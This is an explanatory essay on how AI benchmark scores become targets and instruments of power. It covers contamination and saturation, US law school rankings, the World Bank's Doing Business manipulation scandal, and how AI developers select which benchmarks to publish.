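# How the choice of AI metrics becomes a political instrument and changes what labs optimize

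## AI benchmarks and why measurement changes behaviour

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Developers now publish benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers and investors compare them, and legislators have begun to write benchmarks into law. These uses give developers a reason to raise scores for their own sake. Social scientists had studied this kind of incentive in schools, police departments and central banks for decades before it arose in AI, and much of what they found also applies to AI.

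### Tasks, scores and ratings

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for large language models (the systems behind chatbots), treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon, the ability its designers want to measure. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer only if it matches the reference answer. The overall score is usually a plain average. A model that gets 920 of 1,000 problems right scores 92 percent, whether the 80 it missed were scattered at random or were all the problems with fractions.

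Each step in designing a benchmark leaves room for choice. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI introduced in August 2024, takes real bugs from open-source software projects and counts a bug as fixed when the model's code passes a set of automated tests. The designers could instead have asked the projects' maintainers whether they would accept the code, which might have ranked the models differently.

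A leaderboard is a public list that ranks models by a score or rating, and the ranking can exaggerate small differences. On a 1,000-question test, a score near 92 percent has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way from the sampling of questions alone, so a model that scores 92 percent may be no better than one ranked below it at 91 percent. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

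Some leaderboards use ratings instead of percentages. A rating is a number on a scale where the difference between two models gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess federations have long rated players this way, on a scale that bears the name of the physicist Arpad Elo, and AI leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers, took it over. If model A has the rating Ra and model B the rating Rb, the probability that A wins a comparison is

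P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ra − Rb)/400))

If A leads by 40 points, the exponent is −40/400, or −0.1. Since 10^(−0.1) is about 0.794, P is 1/1.794, or about 0.557, so A wins about 56 percent of comparisons. Equal ratings give 50 percent, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91 percent. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change these probabilities. The same formula works for a model against a task, with the task's difficulty in place of Rb and P as the probability that the model solves the task.

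With 1,000 votes between two evenly matched models, chance alone can move the win rate by about 3 percentage points, which changes the rating by about 22 points. Ratings also depend on voters' tastes, so if voters like long or friendly answers, length and friendliness will raise a model's rating.

### Who acts on the numbers

Developers run benchmarks while building a model to see whether a change has helped, and they will spend heavily to get a high score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Companies then use the results in their marketing to customers and investors. Journalists also report who is ahead. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that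 SWE-bench Verified had long been the gold standard for coding and that American and Chinese developers competed on it for small leads.

Regulators have started using benchmarks more recently. Eriksson and colleagues note that under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models are classified as posing systemic risk. Companies also use benchmarks to govern themselves. OpenAI tracked progress on SWE-bench Verified as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for monitoring dangerous capabilities.

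In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) points out that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file taxes or price insurance. A score on a particular mathematics test matters to them only as evidence of that ability.

### How a score can mislead

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A bar exam, for instance, is weak evidence of a model's legal skill, because answering exam questions is not what lawyers do at work. Eriksson and colleagues also describe a medical model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy but had learned to spot chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains from the training data, the model's performance fell by more than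 20 percent.

Psychologists have two standard checks for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Scores should correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities (convergent validity), and they should not correlate much with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). AI benchmarks have trouble with the second check. Kearns applied a standard factor model, used in psychology to study human abilities, to results from a public leaderboard and found a single dominant factor that appeared to represent model size. Benchmarks with different names may therefore largely measure how big each model is. Scores can also depend on formatting. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, excluded some others because models' failure to follow the answer format, rather than their ability, drove the scores.

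Designers do not often address such problems in advance. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78 percent of benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53 percent came with any evidence of construct validity. The review covers papers from leading academic conferences, so it misses tests that companies release on their own.

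Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later. Such a sharp break is hard to explain except by memorization.

SWE-bench Verified had the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for certain tasks. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, according to The Decoder. Developers need not have cheated, because the bugs come from public code that many of them use for training. Bean and colleagues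 describe a slower process with the same effect. Researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark and drop the rest, so after some years the whole field's methods fit that test, even if no test item ever entered the training data.

OpenAI's researchers found a second defect when they audited 27.6 percent of the benchmark's tasks, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks, or about one in six across the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected working code. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and was near the level where further gains might reflect prior exposure to the answers more than skill.

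A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models from one another. The usual example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, on which several leading models now score above 90 percent. Researchers measure saturation in different ways. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* divides the gap between the top model and the median model by the range of possible scores, and calls a benchmark saturated if the result is below 0.05. A top score of 93 and a median of 89 on a 100-point test would qualify. But the median depends on which models are included, and a few poor ones can make a saturated benchmark appear unsaturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, uses only the top models and tests whether their scores differ by more than the uncertainty in them. It adds that saturation can be good news, since with a valid test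 it may mean that the task is solved.

A held-out test keeps its items from developers so that they cannot train a model on them. GSM8K shows why this is useful, since models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind written by researchers. Bean and colleagues recommend that every benchmark keep some items back. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check hidden items for errors. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified were found because somebody could read them, and people might use a secret test with the same faults to rank models for years.

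### What rankings did to American law schools

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans and other administrators at US law schools about the rankings that the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has published since 1990. They were studying reactivity, in which people or organizations change their behaviour because they are being measured.

*Reverse Engineering and Emotional Attachments as Mechanisms Mediating the Effects of Quantification* (Espeland, 2016) describes how the magazine computed the ranking at the time. Reputation, measured by two surveys, made up 40 percent of a school's score. Selectivity made up 25 percent, graduates' success in finding jobs and passing the bar exam 20 percent, and faculty resources, including the number of library books, 15 percent. Staff standardized the figures, weighted and added them, and rescaled the totals so that the top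 school got 100. The editors wanted to revive a mediocre news magazine by giving consumers useful information, and had no plan to reform legal education.

Espeland and Sauder identified two mechanisms by which rankings changed law schools. The first is commensuration, which turns unlike qualities into one number. Once library books, exam results and strangers' opinions all count towards a single score, a dean can compare the admissions office with the careers office by what each adds to the total, and a school with unusual aims has to compete on the same scale as everyone else. The second is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on the ranking as if it were true and so make it truer. Strong applicants choose the higher-ranked school, and professors who know little about most schools on the reputation survey can fall back on last year's list. Schools' scores were so close that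 tiny changes in the data caused large jumps in rank, so a difference that began as noise could become real.

The effects appeared first in budgets. Schools paid for elaborate record-keeping and statistical analysis, scholarships to attract applicants with high test scores, and publicity about their professors aimed at survey respondents. Admissions offices set target numbers for test scores and grades. They encouraged applications from people they would later reject, since a low acceptance rate counted as selectivity. They also admitted more transfer students in the second year, because those students' grades and scores did not count.

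Employment figures were distorted most. In an interview with the political science site Good Authority, *Law school administrators would like al-Qaeda to go after U.S. News* (2016), Espeland and Sauder recount that schools had typically counted only jobs in law. Then some administrators realized that neither the magazine nor the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, had defined "employed", and they began to count graduates who drove taxis or worked in fast food. Schools that still counted only legal jobs dropped in the ranking. Their administrators then adopted the looser count too, even when they thought it made the statistic less useful, and many schools ended up reporting employment close to 100 percent. Some hired their own graduates until the reporting date had passed, or paid firms to hire them. After the recession of 2008, graduates with large debts and no legal work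 sued. The Bar Association and the magazine began to ask for details of each job, and to make manipulation harder, the magazine stopped publishing some of its weights.

Interviews can show how administrators reasoned, but they are poor evidence of how an entering class would have differed without the ranking. The employment figures are firmer evidence, since better teaching does not explain near-full employment in a bad job market. Many deans detested the ranking but followed it because applicants, employers and trustees did not share their doubts, and because deans had lost their jobs over it.

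Espeland expects manipulation when the rewards are large, the results are public, the gap between the measure and the goal is wide, or the goal is very hard to reach. She expects less of it when people accept the measure as legitimate and have time to improve what it is meant to measure. AI developers face most of the conditions that encourage manipulation, and new models come out more often than law school rankings. However, their results are easier to check, because anyone with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark on it, while an outsider could not easily recount a law school's employed graduates.

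### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People often cite Goodhart's law for all of this, though its original claim is narrower. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart traces it to the early 1970s, when central banks set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to target the measure of money that had had the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many such relations had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He writes that he meant the remark as a joke and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

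*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a general failure in which people use a metric to improve a system but keep optimizing it after this stops helping or becomes harmful. The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

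In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell stated what is now called Campbell's law: the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was police departments where superiors judged officers by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and some probably confessed to burglaries they had not committed, which would have made the statistic wrong and the sentences unjust. Campbell also described a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, which AI researchers would call contamination.

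Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops predicting what it was meant to track. Campbell's law adds that what is being measured also gets worse. Reactivity, in which people change their behaviour because they are being measured, is broader than either because it requires neither an official target nor a loss of accuracy. *U.S. News* was not trying to control anyone with its law school rankings. A law school that responded to its rank by helping more graduates find legal jobs would also be reacting, and everyone would benefit.

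The difference matters for judging what AI developers do. If a company trains a model on many programming exercises because a coding benchmark has become important, that is reactivity. If the model improves just as much at real programming, neither law applies. Goodhart's law applies if the score rises but the model becomes no more useful. Campbell's law applies if the team neglected reliability or security to raise the score and so made the product worse than it would have been.

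### Where power enters

Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Examples include counting taxi drivers as employed lawyers and training an AI model on the test. Capture occurs when a party with a stake in the result controls a metric's definition, data or publication. A school that had captured a ranking could write its rules instead of working around them. The measurer may also have a stake in the result. Goodhart observed that authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may not intervene when they see the people they regulate manipulating the outcome.

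A metric becomes a political instrument when people use it to decide who gets authority, money or official scrutiny. Choosing the metric is then part of the political decision, even if everyone acts in good faith. For example, a valid coding test can become a political instrument if a government uses it to decide which companies to restrict, because someone had to decide that coding ability mattered most.

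Whoever defines a metric, produces its data, or publishes the results has power over it. In the law school case, the magazine defined and published the ranking, but the schools supplied much of the data, which is why so much of the gaming involved that data. Other rankings divide these roles differently, such as the World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy they made it to run a company.

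In AI, the same company may define a benchmark, compete on it, and decide when to abandon it. OpenAI selected the tasks for SWE-bench Verified and competed on it. It later announced that it would stop using the benchmark, recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and began to build its own private tests. The technical case was strong, and OpenAI included its own models in the finding of contamination. The Decoder nevertheless noted that OpenAI may have had an interest in dropping the test, because contamination can make rival models, especially open-source ones, look better. Both reasons may have influenced the decision, and it is difficult to tell from outside how much each counted.

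Developers also produce much of the benchmark results, since they commonly test their own models. Small changes in the wording of a prompt or the format of an answer can change a score substantially, and the means to check scores are often missing. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which only four came with scripts for replicating the results.

Publication is the easiest point to overlook because readers can't see what was left out. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) tried to compare Indian models with the leading American ones and found that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 had reported no score on MMLU or on MATH-500, an older mathematics test. Those were the benchmarks on which the Indian models did best. Saturation is a sufficient reason to drop both, but a developer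 may also omit a test because of its cost or because the result would look bad, and readers can't tell from a blank cell in a table which reason applied.

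## How a country ranking gained power and was captured

The World Bank, a lender owned by its member states, published *Doing Business* annually from 2003 to 2019. The report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized company, and many governments changed their laws to improve their rank. The Bank closed it in 2021, after investigators found that staff had altered countries' data under pressure from managers. Studies by auditors, lawyers and political scientists provide an unusually full record of how the ranking gained influence and how people with a stake in the result took control of it.

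### One rank per country

To produce the ranking, Bank staff sent questionnaires to lawyers, accountants and other experts in each country. The experts estimated how long official procedures would take, and what they would cost, for an imaginary company in the country's largest city, or in its two largest cities if the country had more than 100 million people. For construction permits, the company was building a warehouse of a specified kind. Staff turned the answers into scores for ten topics, such as starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, then combined these into one score and ranked the countries. The process used about 490,000 data points each year, according to the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal audit.

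The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group calculated in *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* that 62.5 percent of the score's weight lay on measures where less is better, such as days, fees and documents. A country could therefore raise its score by abolishing a useful procedure. The Bank corrected some of this. It dropped employment rules from the ranking in 2010 because the measure had counted job protection only as a burden, and it later gave credit for building-safety controls.

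In *Doing Business*, a review the Bank commissioned, outside economists Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021) point out that the experts described a company that obeyed every written rule, even in countries where companies often ignored the rules. The index mostly left out what governments do for business, such as building roads, educating workers and keeping order. It also excluded rules on foreign investment, although many readers took it as a guide for foreign investors. Two economists compared the index with surveys of real firms and found that some firms in countries ranked low for construction permits got them faster than firms in countries ranked high. In *Bad science*, Broome, Homolar and Kranke (2017) conclude that the index lacked construct validity, and add that rankings tend to exaggerate differences between countries with similar institutions.

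At first the Bank published the data without ranks. It added a list of the top 20 countries in the 2005 edition and ranked every country a year later. Bank staff explained in a 2005 paper that a single rank is easy for politicians and journalists to understand and so creates pressure for reform: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

### How the ranking changed what governments did

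Political scientists call ratings of this kind global performance indicators. Broome and colleagues count more than 200 new ones between 2000 and 2015, at least 40 of them from international organizations. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Doshi, Kelley and Simmons explain how such an indicator can influence governments without loans or threats. Ministers know that investors, voters and other governments see their country's rank. A minister who thinks the index is wrong may still try to raise the rank because others believe the index.

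By the 2010s *Doing Business* had few rivals for media attention. Doshi and colleagues searched online media for eight similar indicators and found that it received 65 percent of the mentions. In 2012 Russian President Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise the country's rank from 120th to 50th by 2015 and to 20th by 2018.

To test whether the ranking itself changed policy, Doshi and colleagues first compared the years before and after 2006, when the Bank began to rank every country. They tracked four measures of how hard it was to start a company (days, procedures, cost and minimum capital) in 134 countries, and adjusted for differences in income, political system and loans from the Bank. All four were lower after 2006, but they had already been falling. Once the researchers accounted for that trend, only two were still lower than expected, procedures by about 2 percent and cost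 by about 5 percent, and both results met only a lenient standard of statistical significance. The Bank ranked every country at the same time, so there was no unranked group for comparison, and other events around 2006 could explain some of the drop. But the Bank introduced the ranking gradually, which would tend to hide a sudden effect.

More than 50 governments had set up committees that used the index to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, against 1.2 elsewhere, and rose 11 places while the others fell 13. They also gained more from each reform, 1.03 places against 0.55, which suggests that the committees chose reforms that would count in the index. This is weak evidence that committees caused reform, because governments already keen to reform may have been the ones that formed them. Doshi and colleagues also did not know when the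 committees began, so some of the reforms may have come first.

Their survey experiment gives better evidence of cause, but about a narrower question. They recruited 150 investment professionals in the United States with more than five years' experience and described an unnamed emerging economy with 7 percent growth, 6 percent inflation, 10 percent unemployment and an income of $6,000 per person. One group saw only these facts, a second also read that the country ranked 30th in *Doing Business*, and a third read that it ranked 130th. All three groups rated how likely they were to recommend investing, on a scale from 1 to 7. The group that saw rank 30 averaged 1.13 points higher than the group that saw rank 130. The group that saw no rank averaged 0.98 points higher than the rank-130 group and was not clearly different from the rank-30 group. A bad rank therefore seemed to hurt more than a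 good rank helped, but the effect of the bad rank shrank to 0.59 points and became statistically uncertain when the researchers allowed for the investors' backgrounds.

Because the groups differed only by chance and by what they read, the number itself must have caused most of the gap between ranks 30 and 130. Investment statistics cannot show this, since countries with good ranks may also have better conditions for business. But the investors had only four other facts and no money at risk. Doshi and colleagues stress that the experiment does not prove that a high rank brings investment.

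The third part of the research traces the Indian government's reasoning. Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, promised to raise the country from 130th to 50th place, and later to 30th. Within about a month of his announcement, the industry department published 46 proposals that closely matched the Bank's indicators, including a cut in the time to register a business from 27 days to one. The government also began to rank India's own states, and Modi's finance minister used Bihar's low rank against its chief minister before an election there. Officials lobbied the Bank's team for a better score. When India climbed 30 places and entered the top 100, Modi gave a major speech about it. The case shows that the ranking shaped which reforms the government chose and how it presented them, but not how much India would have reformed without the index. Doshi and colleagues think Modi would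 have been a reformer anyway.

### How China kept its place in 2017

*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of how the Bank's managers changed a rank. To write it, lawyers at WilmerHale, an American firm the Bank hired, reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

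In 2017 the Bank was asking its member states for more capital. Jim Yong Kim, its president, and Kristalina Georgieva, its chief executive, led the negotiations. China was worried about how the increase would affect its ownership share. Georgieva later told the investigators that the Bank would have been in "very deep trouble" if the campaign had missed its goals.

China had ranked 78th in the 2017 edition. From May 2017, senior Chinese officials complained to Kim and others that this did not reflect their reforms. Kim replied that the method might need an update, but urged them to make reforms that would count under the existing one. He said he gave every country that complained the same answer. The officials pressed harder in September and October, as publication of the 2018 edition approached. On 11 October, Kim's office received the final ranking, with China in 85th place. China's score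 had improved, but countries near it in the ranking had improved more.

On 16 October, a manager approved the report for printing. The next day, Kim's aides met the report's managers to discuss how to raise China's rank. One idea was to add data from Taiwan or Hong Kong, which the index ranked separately at 15th and 5th. Staff calculated that China would rank 70th with Hong Kong included. An aide also asked about Macao, but the team collected no data there.

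Georgieva took over on 18 October and, for political reasons, ruled out using Hong Kong. One of the report's managers then suggested counting only the better score of Beijing and Shanghai instead of their weighted average. This would also have raised other countries' scores, so the senior director responsible for the report advised Georgieva on 19 October to publish the real figures and explain them.

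Later that day, a manager heard that Georgieva had asked Simeon Djankov, her adviser and one of the founders of *Doing Business*, to see the report through to publication. Djankov and a few managers looked for figures they could change with some justification and little effect on the rest of the report. They chose three, covering the time and rules for starting a business, the legal rights of lenders and borrowers, and the payment of taxes. For instance, staff had given China only partial credit for a law on secured loans. Because experts disagreed about the law's effect and no other country had it, the managers could give China more credit without changing any other country's score. The three changes raised China's score by nearly one point and its rank by seven places, to 78th, the same as the year before. The Bank published the report on 31 October.

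The managers had first tried to change the definition of the index, but those changes were either politically awkward or helped other countries too. Changing the data worked because each change had a plausible reason and affected only China. Machen and colleagues say that their findings do not imply that Chinese officials acted improperly. Managers at the Bank, who had a stake in its relationship with a shareholder, captured the metric.

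Georgieva had become head of the International Monetary Fund by the time the findings came out. *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* (Gold, 2021) quotes her statement that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. She also denied asking Djankov to get involved, and he denied any part in revising the report. The investigators believed the managers instead, because emails and building access records supported them. They found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes.

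The evidence for the sequence of events is strong because much of it comes from emails written at the time. The motive is inferred more indirectly, from the timing and from the senior director's account that Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he took to mean not angering China during the negotiations.

### The 2020 edition and the closure

In 2019 Djankov ran the department that produced the report. A draft list of the countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov told staff to find a way to move Jordan off the top. When a staff member went to Jordan and found the data correct, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead, partly by changing its figure for the time companies needed to comply with a new sales tax. Djankov also had staff withhold credit for Azerbaijani reforms in three topics, and he brought forward a change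 of method that lowered the country's score further. He told the investigators that he doubted the reforms were real and that the new method was more accurate.

Saudi Arabia was also paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters that the index measured. Machen and colleagues list this as one of several possible motives for the change, since ranking first would have made the advice look effective. Bloomberg (2021) reported that the outside economists' review panel urged the Bank to stop selling some countries advice on how to improve their rank, calling it "an apparent conflict of interest".

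The Bank's auditors interviewed 15 members of the *Doing Business* team. Nine said they had been pressured to manipulate data, and eight of those said they had done so. Because they feared retaliation, they did not report the changes until June 2020, after Djankov had left. The auditors counted 112 late changes to the data in three editions. Nine of these lacked a properly documented reason, and they were the same nine that staff had reported. The index used hundreds of thousands of figures a year, but changing a handful was enough to alter the results that governments cared about.

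An outside panel had recommended in 2013 that the Bank drop the ranking, but the Bank kept it. Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, publicly criticized the method before he resigned in 2018. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, he says that later events proved him right about how easily people could manipulate a country's rank. The Bank paused the report in August 2020 and announced its end on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

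### Whether the reforms did any good

Defenders of the ranking can point to the 2,960 positive reforms that the Bank recorded across 184 economies in the editions from 2010 to 2020. Some governments went on to make reforms that earned them no points. The Independent Evaluation Group found that Morocco's reform committee, which had begun with the Bank's indicators, later took on other problems and worked with regional governments. Indonesia changed more than 70 laws, many of them outside the scope of the index. The evaluators also reviewed 103 rigorous studies of the kinds of reform the index rewarded, and 85 percent found some economic or social benefit.

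But those studies tested reforms, and a rise in rank was poor evidence that a country had made useful ones. The Independent Evaluation Group examined ten countries in detail and found that several had risen far in the ranking without clear results.

| Country | Rank in 2010 edition | Rank in 2020 edition | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 128 | 53 | Economic growth and job growth slowed |
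| India | 133 | 63 | Business groups and foreign investors said they did not feel the benefits |
| Rwanda | 67 | 38 | Fourth in the world for credit, but only 12 percent of firms had bank finance for investment |
| China | 89 | 31 | Analysts could not measure an economic effect |
| Russia | 120 | 28 | Some obstacles grew in business surveys |

Growth depends on much besides business regulation, and these economies might have done worse without the reforms. The evaluators' own statistical tests were inconclusive because the results changed with small changes in the model. But in one country, businesses reported that they still had to meet an official who expected a bribe, even though the government had thoroughly streamlined construction permits. The index also missed useful work. Of 38 Bank country strategies with a *Doing Business* programme, 74 percent mostly or fully achieved their reform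 goals, but in only 45 percent did the indicators also improve.

It is harder to say how much of this was gaming. Alfaro and colleagues heard of countries that made easy technical changes to raise their rank, but Doshi and colleagues looked for gaming in several ways and found no systematic evidence of it. Reforms could also disappoint without any cheating, if a government made a real improvement to a procedure that was not what held businesses back. The evaluators concluded that the Bank should keep using the indicators to start conversations with governments, but not as goals or measures of success. The evidence supports that conclusion well, because the ranking was good at getting governments to act but poor at showing whether their actions had helped.

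### Business Ready, the successor

The Bank's replacement, Business Ready (B-READY), has no overall score. According to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it scores each economy separately on its regulations, its public services and how efficiently things work in practice, as well as on ten topics. For each score, it sorts economies into five groups of equal size. Much of the efficiency data comes from surveys of registered companies. Regulations can earn points for social benefits, such as protecting workers, as well as for making business easier.

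Several safeguards address the failures of 2017 and 2019. A written manual governs approvals, the data system limits access and records changes, and the team includes staff who deal with ethics and undue pressure. Governments may fill in the questionnaires, but the team uses their answers only to check those of private experts. The Bank also publishes the detailed data and tools for recalculating the results, so outsiders can look for errors.

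However, the Bank still answers to the states whose economies it measures, and a country just below the boundary between two groups still has a reason to lobby. The Bank also cannot stop others from ranking countries. When the first edition appeared, covering 50 economies, Lawder reported for Reuters in *World Bank launches new business climate survey* that Hungary, Estonia and Singapore took the top spots in the three main categories. Anyone can also use the published data to calculate a single rank.

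The World Bank published the latest edition, *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* (2025), on 29 December 2025. This interim edition covers 101 economies, and the Bank planned a fuller one for 2026. On average, economies scored about 10 percent lower for efficiency in practice than for their written regulations, according to Macedonia2025's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025*. *Doing Business* could hardly have detected that gap, because its experts assumed that companies followed the rules.

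### What carries over to AI

A difference of nearly one point moved China seven places. Scores on AI leaderboards can be just as close together, so a few debatable grading decisions may determine which company leads. The Chinese case also shows that a ranking can be captured without invented figures. The managers chose among defensible readings of a law according to where each would place China, and the designers of an AI benchmark could choose among defensible grading rules in the same way. In either field, a rater that earns money from those it rates, as the Bank did by selling advice, has a reason to please them.

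The World Bank's *Doing Business* was the dominant ranking of its kind, and the states it ranked were also the Bank's owners and customers. A government that disliked its rank could not easily find another index that investors took as seriously, so it had to make reforms or pressure the Bank. AI, by contrast, has hundreds of benchmarks from many universities and companies, while a few large developers control access to the leading models. A developer with a poor score on one benchmark can publish its score on another without persuading anyone to alter the first. Pressure on AI metrics is therefore more likely to affect which tests people use and which results they publish.

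Outsiders could not rerun *Doing Business* as they can a public AI benchmark, because the Bank kept its exchanges with the experts confidential. Altering a result is therefore riskier in AI, except where held-out tests or unreleased models prevent a rerun. But if a government bases a legal decision on one test, developers can no longer choose which test they are judged by. Much like China in 2017, they would then have a strong reason to try to persuade a single rater.

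## How labs choose scores to publish and train for

As long as no law specifies which test to use, AI developers choose which results to publish. Most do so when they announce a new model, often in a table comparing its scores with those of rivals. The scores they hope to publish also affect how they build the model. A high score can therefore come from a better model, from training aimed at the test, or from selective reporting, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

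### Which benchmarks appear in announcements

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the press releases and blog posts in which 11 leading developers, seven Western and four Chinese, announced 139 models in 2025. Its dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks. For 63.2 percent of these, only one developer reported a score, and 38.5 percent appeared in only one release. Even the most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, which uses problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the tenth most popular appeared in about a quarter.

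Someone comparing two new models will therefore find few tests that both developers reported. This is partly for harmless reasons. The researchers count models that produce images, audio or video as generative models, and a mathematics test would be useless for many of these. Of the benchmarks, 28 percent came out in 2025, so developers who released models early that year could not have used them all. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the more technical documents that accompany a release, so their figures cover what companies advertise, not everything they test.

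Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench, the third most popular benchmark in the dataset, was introduced as a test of coding, but only 53.7 percent of the announcements that used it described it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and Alibaba sometimes listed it under "text". xAI first called it a test of "Coding" and later of "Cost-efficient Intelligence". The reasoning label is defensible, since writing a program takes reasoning. But a customer who reads "reasoning" may expect the model to be good at analysing a contract, and LiveCodeBench gives little evidence of that.

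GPQA Diamond has moved even further from its original purpose. Its designers wrote difficult science questions so that researchers could study how people might check answers they cannot easily verify. Chemistry and physics make up 90 percent of the questions, and biology makes up the rest. The benchmark has become the most popular one among Western developers, who commonly use it as a sign of general knowledge and reasoning. It ranks eighth among Chinese developers.

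Developers continue to use tests with known errors. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60 percent of the exam's mentions in announcements that year came after this report. The exam was new in 2025, so its use would probably have grown anyway, and might have grown faster without the criticism.

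### Benchmarks that developers make or pay for

Developers also increasingly create the benchmarks themselves. Of the people who created the benchmarks in the dataset, 43.9 percent worked in industry and 39.0 percent in academia. For benchmarks from 2025 that Western developers used, 64.5 percent of the creators worked in industry. Baack and colleagues also found 36 benchmarks that a developer had created or helped create and used to evaluate its own model. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own benchmarks.

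A company may build a test because it knows the work its customers do, and such a test can be better than an academic one. But the company then competes under rules it set itself, as OpenAI did on SWE-bench Verified.

A developer can also pay someone else to make the test. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, commissioned mathematicians to write difficult problems for a benchmark called FrontierMath. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported that o3 had solved more than 25 percent of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2 percent. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts the later disclosures that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, that the two organizations had agreed to keep this secret until the o3 announcement, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

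Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake in not being more open, above all with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. He wrote that the agreement had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but said that Epoch was holding back a set OpenAI had not seen, to check results independently.

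In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the o3 version that customers could use, which solved about 10 percent of the problems. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, and the two tests also used different selections of problems. The lower score therefore does not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Choices about how to run a test can more than double a score without anyone cheating, and the developer makes them before it publishes.

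A held-out test can show whether the promise was kept, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude that behaviour like this "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". In January 2026 Epoch reported on GPT-5.2 Pro's attempt at Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems that counted, and the model solved five of those, or 18 percent. It solved ten of the 20 problems that OpenAI had not seen, or 50 percent. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it had, one would expect the model to do better on those than on the others. With so few problems, the comparison could miss a small advantage, but it would not miss a model that had memorized the answers.

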